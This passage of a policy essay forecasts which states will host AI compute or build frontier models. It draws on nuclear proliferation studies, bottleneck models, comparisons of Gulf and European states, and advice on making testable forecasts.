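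| Regular military use | a model, military data, new procedures | unknown, at least several | 20–60 |

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, names 17 countries outside the United States and China with planned AI sites of roughly this size. If half of them finish one, there will be about ten hosts in all. The upper figure assumes that nearly all of them succeed and a few others join. For frontier training, the range allows for only one or two unexpected entrants, because Woodward and Rogoyski see no third state on a credible path to it.

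Military use is the hardest to count, since armies rarely disclose it and can use someone else's model. In 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which its coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers didn't need their own model or chips, so a much smaller state could do the same.

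### What models of nuclear proliferation predict

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a strategic technology spreading from state to state. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided proliferation into exploring nuclear weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it hasn't already, and multinomial logit, which estimates the chance that a country is in each stage. Proliferation was more likely in countries that were economically developed, faced external threats, had no great power to protect them and were poorly integrated into the world economy.

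Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, separated states' opportunity to build nuclear weapons (factors such as uranium, engineers, electricity and economic capacity) from their willingness to do so (factors such as threats, alliances and domestic politics). They modeled starting a weapons program separately from possessing a weapon. Security threats and technical capability predicted which states started a program. Security, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states ended up with weapons.

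Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, reused most of Singh and Way's variables and added foreign help. His model has this form:

yearly risk = baseline risk × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the country and each b is the weight that the data give it. Foreign help has a weight of 2.093, and e to the power of 2.093 is 8.1, so help multiplies the risk by about eight. The same calculation gives the other effects:

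| Factor | Yearly risk of acquiring the bomb is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 31 |
| Long-running rivalry with another state | 11 (weaker evidence) |
| Sensitive foreign help | 8 |
| One more point of democracy on a 20-point scale | 1.12 |
| Alliance with a nuclear-armed state | 0.17 (weaker evidence) |

The threshold for industrial capacity is domestic steel production and more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Because it is based on total size, it works against small states. Israel probably had its first bomb in 1967, when its power stations had only about a fifth of that capacity. In this model, Israel's risk even with French help would have been about a quarter that of a larger, otherwise identical industrial state without help (8.1 ÷ 30.9 ≈ 0.26).

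Israel became a nuclear power largely because France supplied what Israel's economy could not. In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor. Over the next seven years, according to Kroenig, France built a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, provided a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Similarly, a foreign supplier has enabled Abu Dhabi to go beyond what its own industry could do in AI.

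These models are poor at prediction. Kroenig's data contain 5,901 country-years but only nine states that acquired the bomb, three of them with sensitive help. The results held when he dropped China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, and grew stronger when he compared recipients with similar states that got no help. But a very small risk usually remains small even after an eightfold increase, and only four of the twelve recipients he lists are known to have built a weapon.

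*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) identifies five recurring problems in statistical studies of nuclear proliferation. For example, the start and end dates of weapons programs are ambiguous, and the studies often omit important causes such as prestige and bureaucratic power. The paper recommends studying the outliers, which is good advice for AI as well. Experts who don't use statistics haven't done better. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), they repeatedly predicted that one new nuclear state would set off a cascade of others, but proliferation had been limited and slow.

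### Why suppliers help

If outside help matters this much, a forecaster also has to predict who will give it. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds that strategic rather than economic motives explain sensitive nuclear help. A supplier is more likely to help if it shares an enemy with the recipient, and less likely if it is much more powerful than the recipient. Powerful states lose more when others get the bomb, because they can no longer threaten or invade those states so easily. The book also reports that nearly every nuclear-armed state received substantial help at some point. That is far more than three out of nine, so the book must count a wider range of help.

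The motives for supplying civilian nuclear technology look more like those behind AI chip sales. Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* that suppliers use reactors and training to strengthen allies, limit adversaries' influence and get better access to oil. Washington's AI chip deal with the UAE also involves a shared enemy (Iran), a rival to keep out (China) and a partner that can offer investment and electricity.

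Kroenig's theory seems to get the chip deals wrong in one respect. It predicts that the United States, being vastly more powerful than the UAE, would be reluctant to help. The United States probably helps anyway because Nvidia chips don't deter the American military and Washington keeps a good deal of control after the sale. A forecaster should therefore expect the United States to be generous with hosting but much less generous with anything that gives a buyer independence, such as the parameters of a frontier model.

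Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance leads to weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, finds that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them. But Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian program also draws attention and makes a state more vulnerable to sanctions. Hosted AI compute could have either effect, because it gives Emirati engineers practice with very large clusters but also gives Washington more to withhold.

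### Money and organization

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt an innovation, a military must be able to pay for the technology and to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Battleships and aircraft carriers were expensive, which favored rich and powerful states. But rich states often struggle when an innovation requires a major reorganization, because their bureaucracies are slow to change. Smaller, more flexible states can then gain on them.

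A hosted data center costs tens of billions of dollars but requires little change in the army or the ministries, so this theory predicts that data centers will go to rich states. Military AI can be far cheaper, but commanders have to trust it, supply it with good data and change how they make decisions. The theory therefore predicts that Israel, with its technical units and frequent combat, would adopt military AI earlier than its GDP suggests, and it did. The UAE can buy the same software but may find it harder to reorganize its military to use it.

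Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a particular weapon. A count of the countries that "acquired" electricity in a given year would be of little use without knowing how much they had and what they did with it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI capability is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has a working bomb or doesn't. It also points out that software and technical knowledge can be copied indefinitely, while nuclear programs depend on scarce physical materials. A state that has downloaded a model can therefore make a thousand copies of it.

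In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). A forecast based on how states behave would therefore miss most of what determines where frontier AI is, such as where a founder lives or which cloud company offers the best terms. When Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox, Israel lost little sovereignty, but the purchase probably did more for the country's position in AI than any government program that year.

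Alliances have opposite effects on the spread of nuclear weapons and of AI capability. A defense pact with a nuclear power seems to make a state less likely to build a bomb, since it already has protection, while a close relationship with the United States makes a state more likely to host a large AI cluster.

Analysts may undercount nuclear weapons programs because states hide them, but they are more likely to overcount AI campuses because governments and companies advertise them years before building them.

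### A model that starts with permission

For hosting, the size-based baseline can be replaced with a rule about bottlenecks:

working compute = the smallest of (chips the supplier permits, chips somebody will pay for, chips the sites can power)

In November 2025 Abu Dhabi could have paid for millions of chips, and G42 had permission for 87,500 H100-equivalents, but the new campus had no finished buildings to put them in. A year later the UAE had much broader permission, and the limit was how fast Khazna could commission the buildings. Doubling the UAE's wealth would not have added any working chips at either date, but a regression can let higher GDP make up for a lack of permission or buildings.

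In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) similarly describe how a country's AI grows until it runs short of one input, such as chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. Foreign supplies can prolong this growth. An adversary can also attack the scarce input, as Iran did when it struck data centers. The paper's model is qualitative and gives no probabilities, but it explains why a strength in one area can stop adding to growth.

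A state needs money, electricity and permission to buy chips, but it can meet each requirement in more than one way. The money can come from a sovereign wealth fund or a foreign tenant. The state's buyers may get an American export license or be exempt from needing one. Chinese chips are a third option, but a poor one for large sites while Huawei makes so few. Electricity can come from a strong grid or on-site turbines.

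Specialists matter less for hosting compute, because the operator can bring its own. They are essential for building a national model, and a state can train or hire them. Building one doesn't require chips at home, because the developer can rent them abroad, as Abu Dhabi's developer did for Falcon.

Leaders' commitment is the hardest factor to weigh. It matters most where the state owns the utilities and most of the capital, as in Abu Dhabi, because little happens there unless the leaders want it. It matters less where private companies can buy land and power on their own, since the government mainly has to avoid blocking them. Commitment is also easy to infer once a country has succeeded, so forecasters should count only dated actions, such as a budget, a law or a power allocation, that came before the result.

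### Six states that took other paths

Six states that are rich, small or known for technology can test the model. The table scores them next to the UAE.

| State | Permission for chips | Money | Power for a large site | Specialists | Leaders' commitment | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | license or approved list | very strong | strong | hires them | early and strong | first 200 MW nearly ready |
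| Kuwait | license required | very strong | weak | few | late | little at home |
| Brunei | no special requirement | strong per head | very weak | few | weak | no large project |
| Norway | no license needed | very strong, but abroad | strong | fair | moderate | growing host |
| Switzerland | no license needed | strong | fair | very strong | moderate | research and its own model |
| Luxembourg | no license needed | strong per head | very weak | attracts them | moderate | small supercomputer |
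| Estonia | no license needed | weak | very weak | fair | strong for digital government | early use of AI |

Kuwait is the most useful comparison, since it has a fund of around $1 trillion, a similar economy and the same need for American licenses. According to Alexander, the Gulf had about 1 gigawatt of data centers built or under construction at the end of 2024. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40 percent and Qatar 10 percent, which left 10 percent for Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain together. He partly blames Kuwait's leaders for its small share, because they were late to adopt an AI strategy. Bahrain is much poorer than Kuwait, but it adopted a "Cloud First" policy in 2017 and got the region's first very large cloud data center two years later, which supports his view that policy matters.

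But Kuwait also had rolling power cuts in the summer of 2024 and again in 2025. A government short of electricity has good reason not to promise a gigawatt to OpenAI. The elected parliament repeatedly fought with the cabinet until the emir suspended parliament in 2024. Late leadership, a weak grid and political deadlock all predict the same result, so we can't tell from Kuwait's case which of them mattered most.

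A model that counted only state money would predict little AI compute in Norway, because the country's oil fund can't build data centers at home. Yet Europe 2031 forecasts that Norway will have 9 percent of Europe's AI compute by 2031. That is about 1.9 gigawatts, or 340 watts per resident, compared with 86 watts in the UAE if only Stargate's first gigawatt is running. Cheap hydropower and foreign tenants can apparently substitute for the sovereign fund and determined ruler that people usually credit for Abu Dhabi's rise. The forecast depends on announced projects, so Norway isn't an outlier yet, but it could become one.

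Brunei, Luxembourg and Estonia show that size still matters for the smallest states. A 1-gigawatt site would at least double electricity use in each, compared with a 5 percent increase in the UAE. In Estonia, it would also cost more than three-quarters of annual GDP. Outside estimates put Brunei's sovereign fund at around $70 billion, so paying for one site would use up half of it. A foreign company could fund a site in any of the three countries, but it could not supply the larger grid that the site would need.

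Estonia has concentrated on using AI. In 2025 it began giving secondary school students access to AI tools through a national program. Luxembourg ranks highly for the number of AI specialists it attracts per head, but its MeluXina supercomputer has only about 800 A100 chips. These are equivalent to about 240 H100s, or 0.4 per 1,000 residents, which is close to Germany's figure for its Jupiter supercomputer.

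Switzerland is an outlier of a different kind. It has the most AI authors and inventors per head, and its public supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed. In 2025 its universities used Alps to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Switzerland used more training compute than the UAE used for K2-V2, the UAE's largest model that year, and did so without a giant campus or a deal with Washington. Both countries' models are far from the frontier. A forecast that tracks only gigawatts of computing capacity would miss Switzerland.

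### How much do these cases prove?

The table is weaker evidence for the five factors than it may appear. Five factors with three possible scores each give 243 combinations, with only eleven states to test them on, including the four original cases and Saudi Arabia. Anyone who knows the results can find scores that fit. Norway prompted the rule that a tenant's money can replace the state's, so it can't also count as evidence for that rule. Brunei is weak on nearly every factor, so almost any theory would predict its result.

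Patterns can easily mislead forecasters, as the dates of national AI strategies show. These dates separate Kuwait from the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which acted between 2017 and 2019. But Estonia and Luxembourg also published AI strategies in 2019, and neither became a large host.

A better test is to hide the results, have the model predict past years, and compare its predictions with what happened. PNNL, an American national laboratory, used this method, called "back-casting", to check its model of nuclear proliferation. It took Singh and Way's categories as the correct answers and found that social and technical factors together predicted better than technical factors alone.

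A forecaster who tried this for AI with only the information available in 2019 might well have picked the UAE, which had huge funds, an AI minister, a national strategy and G42. By the same method, the forecaster would probably have picked Qatar and Saudi Arabia too, and might have missed Norway. The forecaster would also have left out American permission, the most important condition in the model, because Gulf buyers didn't need a license for ordinary AI chips until 2023. The next important condition may be just as hard to foresee.

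### Forecasts of compute by region

Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026 and will have around 370 by 2031. It projects that growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are scarce. In its default scenario, the United States has just under 70 percent of the total in 2031, China about 15 percent and Europe a little over 5 percent. The rest of the world reaches around 11 percent by the end of the decade.

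The 11 percent figure depends heavily on announced projects. Dividing 370 by 1.25 gives a world total of about 300 gigawatts in 2030, so the rest of the world would need 33 gigawatts to reach that share. Europe 2031 lists nearly 24 gigawatts of planned sites in six countries, including all 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. Existing sites and smaller projects would have to supply the other 9 gigawatts. If builders finish only half of the listed capacity and everything else goes as expected, the share falls to about 7 percent. The world total wouldn't shrink, because chip production limits it and the chips would go to other countries.

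Europe 2031 acknowledges that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe are riskier, and that some European sites may never be built. Its figure for China comes from a database of chip owners, but its figures for Europe and the rest of the world come from lists of sites, so OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi would count for the UAE. Shares also depend on the unit used. China has 11.5 percent of today's compute in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because China's chips do less work per watt.

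Forecasters disagree even more about the world total. Alexander cites two 2025 estimates, one from the consulting firm McKinsey and one from the investor Brookfield. The table shows what share of each total the UAE would have.

| Forecast | Starting capacity | Future capacity | UAE share with 1 GW | UAE share with 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 | 30 GW | about 300 GW in 2030 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
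| McKinsey | 44 GW | 156 GW in 2030 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Brookfield | 15 GW | 82 GW in 2034 | 1.2% | 6.1% |

The starting figures differ by a factor of three, so the three forecasts must use different definitions of AI capacity. A prediction that the UAE will have "2 percent of world compute" means little without a stated definition.

### Old capabilities become cheap while the frontier moves

Only a few states will have the best AI at any given moment, but more will reach any fixed level of ability over time, which compute forecasts can obscure. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed to match it every eight months, the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Meanwhile, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 a year, and the table uses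 2.5.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model (million US$) | Cost of a new frontier model (million US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 354 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 125 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 44 | 15,600 |

After three years, almost any government could afford the old capability, but only a few companies and states could afford the new one. The new one would cost $8 billion if the cost of the newest models doubled each year, or $43 billion if it grew 3.5 times a year. Cheaper chips would further reduce the cost of the old model. Most states wouldn't need to train it, since they could download an open-weight model.

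Cyberattacks show both trends. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting browser flaws, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open model. But K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 of them on average.

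A good forecast should give the date when a state will reach a fixed level of AI capability and, separately, how far behind the leader it will be. Which matters more depends on the danger. If a certain level of capability is enough to help someone build a biological weapon, the number of states that can reach that level matters more, and it will grow quickly. The gap matters more when two armies use AI against each other, because the better model may win.

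### Advice for forecasters

A forecast needs a date, a unit and a clear event so that it can turn out to be wrong. An example is "At least 1 gigawatt of AI data centers will be in operation in the UAE on December 31, 2030, whoever owns them." "The UAE will be an AI superpower" is too vague to test. A second forecast could cover the chips that Emirati companies own and operate, since the two numbers may move in different directions.

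Announcements deserve a discount that depends on how far the project has come:

expected capacity = sum of (capacity at each stage × chance that it operates by the date)

For the Abu Dhabi campus in 2030, one might give the two finished buildings a 95 percent chance, the rest of Stargate UAE 60 percent and the other 4 gigawatts 10 percent:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 gigawatts

These chances are guesses, and someone who trusts Khazna more could defend a higher total, but the full 5 gigawatts is hard to justify. The chances also depend on each other, because a new war or a change of policy in Washington would affect every phase at once. A range of about 0.2 to 2.5 gigawatts therefore reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure.

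For a state that hasn't announced anything, a forecaster can start with the bottlenecks. Estonia could not host 5 gigawatts of compute by 2030 even with strong government support. Kuwait could move quickly if it fixed its electricity supply, so its forecast range should extend well above the most likely result, which is small.

It also helps to decide in advance which news should change the estimate, because a press release can otherwise seem as important as a working site:

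| Event | What should change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI runs regular work on chips in the first two Abu Dhabi buildings | raise the estimate for the rest of the gigawatt |
| No work on the next eight buildings by mid-2027 | lower the UAE's 2030 estimate toward 200 megawatts |
| G42 loses its license-free access in April 2027 | lower the estimate for Emirati-owned chips, but much less for American-owned ones |
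| Iran strikes Gulf data centers again | lower the estimates for the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together |
| Kuwait or Qatar connects several hundred megawatts for a named tenant | raise that country's estimate, even if its announced total stays the same |
| Beijing stops the release of new open-weight models | lower the number of states that can run near-frontier models on their own, though they keep what they have downloaded |
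| A developer outside the United States and China matches a current frontier model | raise the upper limit for frontier training |

A new memorandum of understanding, a higher place in a composite ranking or a larger investment pledge should change these estimates very little.
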